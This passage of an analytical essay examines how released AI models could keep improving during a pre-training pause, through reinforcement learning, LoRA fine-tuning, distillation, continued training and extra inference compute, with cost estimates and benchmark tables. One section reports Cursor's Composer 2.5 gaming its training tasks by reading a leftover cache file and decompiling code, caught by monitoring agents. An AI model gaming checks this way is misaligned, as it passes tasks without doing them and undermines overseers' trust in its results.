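On CursorBench, the released model went from far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to nearly level with it, and it passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2. But CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and the company had trained the model for that kind of work. The gains were smaller on public tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 did in Cursor's software, but less than a point higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a set of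 command-line tasks, the gain was between 11 and 14 points by either comparison.

Cursor hasn't published how much of this came from RL and how much from the extra pre-training on code. In a smaller experiment, it gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three amounts of extra pre-training, followed by identical RL runs. The versions with lower loss on code earned higher rewards after RL. So the quality of the base model affected the results of RL, at least in this case.

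Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the model was trained from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 but with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The new model scored 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6 points more than Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, it ranked third on the firm's index of coding agents and first on a hard set of programming tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

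Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 used far more compute than R1-Zero. The Decoder reports that 85 per cent of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL. If the remaining 15 per cent is Moonshot's original work, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot. A marketing firm's guide to the base model (Digital Applied, 2026) lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, on which K2.5 builds. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Cursor's share would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

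At 40 per cent of the chip's peak speed, that would take around 12 million H100 hours and cost $24 million at the hourly price DeepSeek assumed. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three, since K2.5 had more training than K2 and RL tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training. Even so, Cursor probably spent about a hundred times as much as DeepSeek had on R1-Zero.

When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it also said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This suggests that Cursor did not expect further RL on the released base, Kimi K2.5, to be enough.

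### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, a freeze on new base models sets an upper limit on what anyone can get by applying RL to released weights. If RL can add abilities, the limit is much less clear.

The usual test is pass@k, in which the model makes k attempts at each problem and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem in a single attempt therefore has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

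*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare base models with their RL-trained versions on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes good solutions more frequent but adds no new ones and loses some rare ones.

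A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by guessing. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. The model had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems from a primary-school maths test, and on five of six from AIME. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing wasn't the main reason for the result.

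Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found nearly the same pattern with a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 AIME problems. They also built a mixture of the base and trained models. The base model writes the solution, but the trained model supplies the token wherever their first choices differ, which happens at about 4 per cent of positions.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model | Mixture |
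|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The mixture replaces about one token in 25 and recovers about nine-tenths of the gain from RL in single attempts. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain in the main experiment. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent. They suggest, but did not test, that RL may make the model better at recognising when its reasoning has gone wrong. Pauses and openings such as "Wait" and "Alright" made up less than 3 per cent of the replacements they examined, while about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

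Supporters of the other view reply that most of these experiments were too short. Researchers on ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, reported that prolonged training had expanded what their model could solve. Khatri and colleagues ran one model for 7,400 steps, which they describe as 3.5 times as long as ProRL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support for both sides. In one experiment, RL fixed 29 problems that the base model had got wrong on its first try, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In another, training seemed to have stopped helping, but a further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent.

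Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the result depends on the task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On most maths tests, the trained model solved more problems than the base model on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, the success rate after training rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

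Even that doesn't prove that the model learned anything new. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. It has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail the test. If RL raises the success rate of the same method to once in 500 attempts, that chance rises to 87 per cent, and an old but extremely rare ability looks like a new one. Cheng and colleagues prove this more generally, and *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) also treats pass@k as only one imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

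To address the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, Cai and colleagues alternated ordinary RL with fine-tuning on a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then returned to RL. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The new solutions came partly from the teacher, so the result is weak evidence about what RL can do alone. But it suggests that anyone with access to a stronger model or a good human tutor can fairly easily raise the limits Yue and colleagues found.

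The largest relevant run is Cursor's RL training of Composer 2. On tasks the model had not trained on, both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose during the run. The comparison starts after the extra pre-training on code, so it isolates the effect of RL fairly well, though Cursor published only curves for its own tests. The result deserves some weight because most of the sceptical evidence comes from much smaller models trained for a few hundred steps on maths.

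So short runs of RL mostly make existing abilities more reliable, while longer runs on varied tasks, or runs with some outside help, probably add something more. This distinction matters less for a pause than the dispute over it suggests, because an ability that appears once in 100,000 attempts has no practical use until training makes it common. Reliability also matters more in long jobs, where errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step job about 12 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 82 per cent of the time.

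Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams keep roughly the same chassis and engine all year but still make the car much faster. On that view, a freeze on new base models would cap capabilities some way above what the released models can do today.

### Why the returns diminish

One reason to expect a slowdown is that each RL attempt gives the model little information. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pre-training, where each token provides about 3 bits on average once the model has learned the basics. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit, a maximum reached only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the average is 0.08 bits.

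An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Attempts at tasks that take a person hours may run to a million tokens, in which case pre-training gives about a million times as much information per token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so its right-or-wrong rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits, well under a megabyte. It is hard to explain how so little information could raise the model's score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent unless the base model already contained most of what was needed.

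Ord suspects that RL improves models deeply but only in the subjects the developer chose to train, whereas pre-training improved them at thousands of things nobody had planned. Cheng and colleagues' results partly fit this. Training on maths always helped with maths but improved some other abilities and damaged others, and training on the same maths problems moved a Qwen model's and a Gemma model's scores in opposite directions on many tests. If Ord is right, a year of RL on released models would bring large gains in programming and maths and much smaller ones elsewhere.

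He qualifies the argument, since one bit about whether a program works can be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum post. Developers are also finding ways to get more information from each attempt. When Composer 2.5 made a specific mistake in a long session, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

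Experiments show the slowdown directly. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question and found that the results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score at the start, C is the compute spent on RL, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes three-quarters of the possible gain by three times C_mid and 90 per cent by nine times C_mid. In the largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

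The ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of tasks, so it can change. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent of problems solved. Larger models also had higher ceilings, but a pause would rule out training new ones. New tasks also help. Cursor found that its model was solving most of the training problems, which left little to learn from them, so the company kept creating harder ones during the run.

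The ceilings for the largest models are less clear. When Cheng and colleagues extended two of their runs to nearly twice the compute, one flattened as the S-curve predicts and the other kept rising steadily. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its runs were too short to locate the ceiling.

### Tasks, graders and the rising price

Good training tasks are hard to make because models learn to cheat on them. When asked to rebuild a deleted function, Cursor's Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out the function's signature from it. In another case, it decompiled Java code to recover the missing part. Cursor caught these tricks with monitoring agents, but a small team might not notice them until it had spent its budget rewarding them.

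RL works less well on tasks without a checkable answer. DeepSeek used a second model to judge how helpful R1's answers were, and during one test the judge's scores went up while performance on programming contests went down. It avoided such judges for R1-Zero. This limits what RL can easily improve. Someone could train a released model to break into systems with the same loop that DeepSeek used for maths, because a program can check whether an attack on a test computer has worked. The same loop wouldn't work for pathogen recipes, which no program can check and which would take weeks per attempt to test in a laboratory.

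The length of the tasks has become another obstacle. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk at Cornell on 20 November, cites figures from Microsoft's AI division, which Lambert does not count among the leading laboratories. On one day of the division's RL training, a typical attempt at a software-engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 exchanges between the model and its tools, while maths and science problems took about 7 minutes. Laboratories also pay for models that grade the answers, and for monitoring, which OpenAI put at about 20 per cent of the compute used for the inference being monitored.

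Lambert concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming too expensive for most groups, as pre-training had by early 2023. He thinks open developers can solve this, but only with a lot of money and commitment. In the talk, he shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and RL rise from 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 55 per cent at the end of 2026, while pre-training falls from 67 to 7 per cent.

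These shares also explain why the early gains took so little extra compute. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most models before late 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. A developer could then triple its post-training compute and barely increase the total. New reasoning methods made this worthwhile, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that they gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. The leading laboratories can no longer expand so easily, because post-training is now the largest part of their training compute and tripling it would more than double the total.

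### Who could keep going during a pause

University groups can already run RL on small models. Cheng's team at Berkeley trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters for 200 to 350 steps, which improved their maths scores but left them far below the frontier. A typical training pause would not stop this work. It poses little danger by itself, but it produces better methods that larger groups can copy.

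A start-up, a wealthy individual or a well-organised criminal group could carry out a run the size of R1-Zero's. That run used 512 chips, roughly a twentieth of the smaller number that Barnett gives for training a frontier model, for about eight days. Repeating it on Kimi K3, which uses 2.8 times as many parameters per token as V3, would cost about $570,000 at the same rental price, if the attempts were equally long and the larger model caused no extra problems. But Moonshot has already given its models far more RL than that, so the repeat would add little in mathematics or programming. The money would achieve more if spent on a narrow skill that Moonshot had neglected or deliberately left out, provided a program could check the results.

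Improving a strong released model across a broad range of tasks, on the scale of Composer 2.5, probably takes tens of millions of dollars, skilled engineers and a large supply of realistic tasks. Many technology companies and most governments have the money, but fewer have the tasks. Cursor builds its tests from its engineers' daily work and runs hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at a time for the model to practise on. A newcomer would need a year or more to build something similar.

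The AI developers themselves are best placed to continue. They have the staff, the tasks and the chips, and a ban on new pre-training would free some of those chips for RL. The ban would directly stop only work that takes up about 7 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute, on SemiAnalysis's estimate, and would not restrict the 55 per cent.

Enforcement would be harder than for pre-training, because RL doesn't have to happen in one place. Most of the work is generating attempts, which separate machines can do independently. For Composer 2, Cursor generated these attempts on clusters across the United States and Europe. After each training step, it sent them only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes, through ordinary cloud storage. An inspector looking for one enormous data centre could miss such a run. However, Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's commercial RL platform,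 under an authorised partnership, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026). A government could require such platforms to report large RL jobs, although a group with enough chips of its own would not need one.

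## Fine-tuning, distillation and continued training

RL needs a checker and many attempts at each task. Anyone who already has good text can skip both and train a released model on it directly, using the same next-token prediction as in pre-training. The text may be a few thousand worked examples, the outputs of a stronger model, or a large collection of new documents. The cost ranges from under a hundred dollars to that of a new frontier model, depending mainly on the amount of text.

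### Fine-tuning on examples

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, so for each one the machine must also store the latest correction and running averages of past corrections, often at higher precision than the weight itself. *LoRAFusion* (2025) puts the total at 16 bytes of memory per weight, while running the model at ordinary precision takes 2. A model with 27 billion weights therefore needs about 430 gigabytes for full fine-tuning and 54 to run.

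Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. It replaces each weight matrix W, with n rows and k columns, by

W′ = W + γBA

where B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Only A and B change during training. The number r, called the rank, is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts 131,000, or 128 times fewer. By *LoRAFusion*'s formula, the memory for that matrix falls from 268 megabytes to 38.

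A LoRA run needs only slightly more hardware than inference, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the American AI company Thinking Machines. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as inference. LoRA also takes about two-thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning, because it does not compute updates for the frozen weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that individuals can now fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

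Fine-tuning prices are correspondingly low. Training three times on 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each uses 60 million tokens. Together AI, a cloud company, charges $1.05 per million tokens to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, so the job costs $63. The same job costs $900 on Kimi K2.7 Code, which has about a trillion parameters, and $2,400 on GLM-5.2. Someone who would rather not show the data to a company could rent a single H100 for $3.99 an hour instead. A LoRA run on the Qwen model would take four or five hours at 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed, for a total of $16 to $20. Writing or collecting the examples would cost far more than either option.

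LoRA's small size limits how much it can learn. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked solutions, but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded its capacity. A rank-256 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 0.7 billion parameters. Networks can store roughly 2 bits per parameter, and text carries around 1 bit per token, so this LoRA would reach capacity after roughly a billion tokens. That is enough for most sets of hand-written examples but far too little for a second round of pre-training.

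Fine-tuning on examples works best for teaching a format, a house style or one well-defined job, and it can damage other abilities. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) quotes earlier work saying that low-rank training (LoRA) "learns less and forgets less". Experiments reviewed in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also indicate that full fine-tuning follows the new examples more closely, while LoRA stays closer to what the model learned before. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when they score equally on the new task.

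Fine-tuning a reasoning model on examples that contain only questions and final answers may cause it to stop writing out its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines this problem. One remedy it tests is a simple form of distillation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writes a short explanation for each training example. This produced usable text for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples.

### Learning from a stronger model

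Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual version for reasoning. The developer collects questions with known answers, has the teacher write a full solution to each, discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. An older version also uses the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains more information than the text alone. But companies that sell closed models often don't reveal those probabilities, and they are hard to use when the teacher and student have different tokenizers.

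DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models remains one of the best public measurements. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
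| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters and scores around nine-tenths as high. The smallest student still does well on MATH, a set of competition problems, but its AIME score is nearly two-thirds lower than R1's. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it scores only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

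Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Generating that many with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $40,000 at Together AI's price of $10 per million output tokens. Training Qwen3.8-27B on them for one pass would add $4,200. The total of $44,200 is less than a quarter of the chip cost of DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero, and a university department could afford it.

How much training compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. For the models distilled from R1, Epoch AI finds that it reduced the pre-training compute needed by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch regards that spread as suspicious and guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, probably less than ten. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, a fully open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation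 was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

A student model can also pick up a teacher's way of writing solutions without much of the ability behind it. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions from three commercial models. This raised its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, while training on bare answers raised it only to 3.4 per cent. On the harder MATH problems, full solutions raised the score from 1 per cent to between 12.1 and 16.3 per cent, little more than the 11.3 per cent reached with bare answers. The starting score below 1 per cent on GSM8K also suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form before fine-tuning, which is quick to fix. Factual knowledge transfers poorly too. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's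 "mini" models, which it treats as distilled, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

### How much open developers rely on closed teachers

If open models progress mostly by copying closed ones, a pause that stopped new closed models would soon stop new open ones too. American security agencies roughly accept that premise. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and alleges that six of them extracted billions of tokens from American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

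People who train open models tend to think distillation has a smaller effect. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* places it mainly in early fine-tuning, on roughly a million prompts, where it gives the model initial reasoning habits that RL then builds on. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and thinks its share of the final performance is shrinking as RL grows. Builders of open training recipes have also struggled to get better results by switching to the strongest models as teachers, and sometimes a smaller one works best.

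*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that cutting off the closed teachers would not slow Chinese laboratories much. It argues that they distill because it is cheaper than paying human experts to write solutions, as Western laboratories do, and that they could hire experts too. Its main example is R1-Zero, which learned to reason by RL alone. The American agencies' allegation that DeepSeek also distilled American models for V3, the base of R1-Zero, weakens this example. If the allegation is true, V3 may have contained some of the teachers' reasoning before RL began.

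Neither side has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without a closed teacher, which would settle much of the disagreement. The amount of copying is weak evidence of how much it helped. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges Anthropic counted and Moonshot for 3.4 million, yet Moonshot has the stronger open models. The agencies' evidence shows that copying happened on a large scale, but Lambert's account of what it contributes fits better with how much these companies now spend on reinforcement learning.

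Developers can also use open models as teachers, which doesn't require fraudulent accounts. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Open models would stay available as teachers during a pause, whatever the closed companies did.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

During a pause, developers could still use the outputs of the strongest existing models to train weaker ones. This process, called distillation, could close some of the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 for as long as Anthropic kept selling access to Fable, though Anthropic could restrict that access to chosen customers. The larger question is whether the student model could keep improving after it caught up with its teacher, since ordinary distillation would no longer help.

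A student model can outperform its teacher if a checker removes the teacher's wrong answers before training. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40 per cent of the time. A student trained on all its answers will tend towards 40 per cent as well. But if the teacher tries each problem four times, it will solve about 87 per cent of them at least once, and a student trained only on the correct solutions may learn to produce them on the first try.

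*What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) measured this with models that generate images from text. On one test, the original student scored 58.6. After training on checked images from the teacher, it scored 91.4 with a single attempt. The teacher scored 91.1 when a checker picked the better of two attempts and 93.6 when it picked the best of four. A student trained on the teacher's unchecked first attempts only matched a single teacher attempt. Checking therefore raised the student above its teacher by about as much as the teacher would gain from a second attempt. The margin may differ for language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on images.

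*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) applies the same filter to command-line tasks, with open models as both teacher and student. A smaller Qwen model starts a task, GLM-5.2 takes over partway through, and the Qwen model trains on GLM-5.2's continuation only if the result passes the task's official test.

Developers can also combine several teachers. They start from one fine-tuned model, use RL to make separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then train a single student to match all of them. The student attempts a task, and the specialist in that field scores each token of the attempt. Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that the student matched or beat the best specialist in most fields. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among later models trained this way. The student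 mostly gains breadth, since one model does what previously took several.

Merging specialist models often loses some of their improvement. In *P²-MOPD* (2026), the standard method recovered less than half of the specialists' improvement in its worst field, while a refined version recovered nearly 90 per cent. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that can leave a student model worse than it started if the teachers' guidance isn't checked. For one of the students tested, checking didn't help either.

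A model can even teach itself if the filter is good enough. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write solutions and judge them repeatedly. The model got worse at two coding tests when trained on all of its solutions, but better when trained on the ones that passed its own checks. Distillation filtered this way is almost RL, and it has the same weakness, because the student can't learn from a problem that neither it nor any teacher ever solves.

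During a pause, distilled models could somewhat surpass the best teacher on tasks with a reliable checker, but further gains would be slow and depend on RL. On tasks without a reliable checker, such as judging a legal strategy or planning a biology experiment, they probably could not surpass the teacher. The teachers could still improve, because closed laboratories could keep training their models with RL or release stronger ones finished before the pause.

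### Continued training on new documents

A base model contains almost nothing about events after its training data ends, and little about subjects the data barely covered. Continued training fills these gaps by again training the model to predict ordinary text, using far more text than fine-tuning does.

Training on a small amount of new text teaches a model little, because it usually has to see a fact in many forms before it can use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) addresses this by generating more text from the original. Its method lists the people, places and things in each book of a 1.3-million-token collection, then generates 455 million tokens of new passages about how they relate. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two passes through the new text took about 41 hours.

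To limit forgetting, one batch in ten came from RedPajama, a public collection of general text. Moonshot and the other developers can mix in their own pre-training data at this stage, but outsiders rarely have it and must use a public substitute. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the model trains on the new material first and then relearns what it lost from a teacher. The teacher is the earlier copy of the model, which anyone with the released weights already has.

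Training runs described by the same name can differ greatly in size. The compute figures below are estimates that assume six FLOP per active parameter per token, except the figure for Mi:dm, which its developer published.

| Run | Starting point | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|
| New facts from a collection of books | Llama 3 8B | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 1 billion tokens in one language or subject | Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
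| Mi:dm 2.0 Base, a Korean model | nothing | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Kimi K2.5, on 15 trillion tokens | Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The Gemma run, from *OptiMer* (2026), used eight chips and would take about half a day at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Kimi K2.5 took about 17 times as much compute as the whole pre-training described in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), although Moonshot was only adding to an existing model. K2 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes 15 trillion more, of text and images, starting from a copy saved near the end of K2's training. (This also roughly doubles the earlier estimate of what Cursor spent on Composer 2.5, to about $46 million, because Cursor's share was a multiple of the compute in the base.)

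Moonshot called this run "continued pretraining" when it announced Kimi K2.5 and "joint pre-training" in its technical report. Both names are reasonable, which makes it hard to define what a pause should cover. If the rule bans pre-training but exempts changes to existing models, a developer could take any open base, double its training and call the result a modification. A ban on all further training on general text would also cover the half-day Gemma run.

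Some of what used to be fine-tuning now happens during pre-training. SK Telecom mixed instruction-and-answer examples into the late pre-training of its A.X K2 model, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor, by contrast, used most of the compute in its continued training of Kimi K2.5 on general code data, then trained on longer documents, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. An inspector could much more easily measure how much compute each developer used than decide which stage it belonged to.

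Continued training has no obvious stopping point. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows the loss on Cursor's own code falling in proportion to the logarithm of the training done, so each doubling of training reduced the loss by about the same amount. Each further gain takes more training than the last, but a developer with enough chips and suitable text can keep improving the model.

### How much better data an old base can absorb

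Whether continued training could replace new base models depends partly on where pre-training progress comes from. Someone could train an old base model on better data, but it would get little of the benefit of better model designs because its own design is fixed.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better model recipes. They took a published recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations from different years, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and adding them explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so an old recipe could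 use new data nearly as well as a new recipe could.

But Patel and Han trained every model from scratch, and a released base has already spent its compute on older data. Suppose its pre-training took compute C, and someone continues with a fraction f of that on data that is m times as efficient. If each unit of compute on the better data is worth m units on the old, the result is at best equivalent to a model trained on the old data with compute

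(1 + f × m) × C

A 12-fold gain from better data over six years is about 1.5-fold a year. With data one year better, a run a tenth the size of the original brings the base model to 1.15C, only slightly more than the 1.10C it would reach with the old data. A run as large as the original brings it to 2.5C, but a run that size is pre-training, and a pause with a compute limit would probably stop it. Even with six years of better data, the small run brings the base model to only 2.2C, while a new model trained from scratch with the original budget reaches 12C.

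This simple sum may underestimate the gains from further training, because developers save their best data for the end of training, where they think it helps more. It certainly underestimates the gains in a single field. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, one of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey, produced far larger gains on science and maths tests than the sum predicts. General pre-training uses little of its compute on any one subject, so a modest run can multiply the amount of good material a model has seen on that subject without changing much else.

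Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for big models, which have room to learn from nearly everything. Their own largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times less than Kimi K2.5's. Very selective filtering can even hurt big models, because it leaves so little text that they must train on it dozens of times. A pause would give open developers time to produce better text with the models they already have, but Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they leave open how far it can stretch a limited supply of human writing.

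## Spending more computation on each task

An ordinary training pause would also not stop users from getting better answers from unchanged weights by using more inference-time compute on each task. They would need the extra compute every time, whereas improvements from further training carry over to later tasks.

### Longer reasoning

The simplest method is to let a model trained with RL to reason write more before it answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), accuracy on most tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the output's length. So if going from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens adds three points, the next three points take another 10,000 tokens, and the three after that take 20,000.

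Longer reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports scores for the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the score on Terminal-Bench from 37.1 to 46.4, and on MCP-Mark, a test of using outside software, from 26.5 to 38.0. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it added only one point, from 72.1 to 73.1.

Long tasks can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, which is 128,000 tokens for V3.2. The model hit that limit on about a fifth of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. DeepSeek then cleared the record of earlier searches whenever the space was 80 per cent full, so the model could keep working, and the score rose from 51.4 to 67.6.

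More reasoning does little to make up for facts a model never learned. The smaller gpt-oss model does well on AIME, where it writes over 20,000 tokens per problem, but it falls behind on the science questions in GPQA, which OpenAI attributes to its size. Larger models have the same weakness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, at its highest effort setting, matches leading closed models on many reasoning tests but trails them on tests of academic knowledge.

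### Repeated attempts with a checker

When a program can check the answer, the user can run the model many times and keep an attempt that passes. If the attempts are independent and the checker never errs, the chance of success in n attempts follows the same formula as pass@k, where p is the success rate of a single attempt:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a p = 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt and makes n = 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent.

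Real gains are smaller, partly because a model's chance of success varies widely between problems. Suppose it solves half the problems in a set 10 per cent of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 5 per cent, but 50 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of the set. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found this pattern in published results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model. It solved competition maths problems 27 per cent of the time on average, so the formula predicts 96 per cent after ten attempts. The measured success rates gave 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

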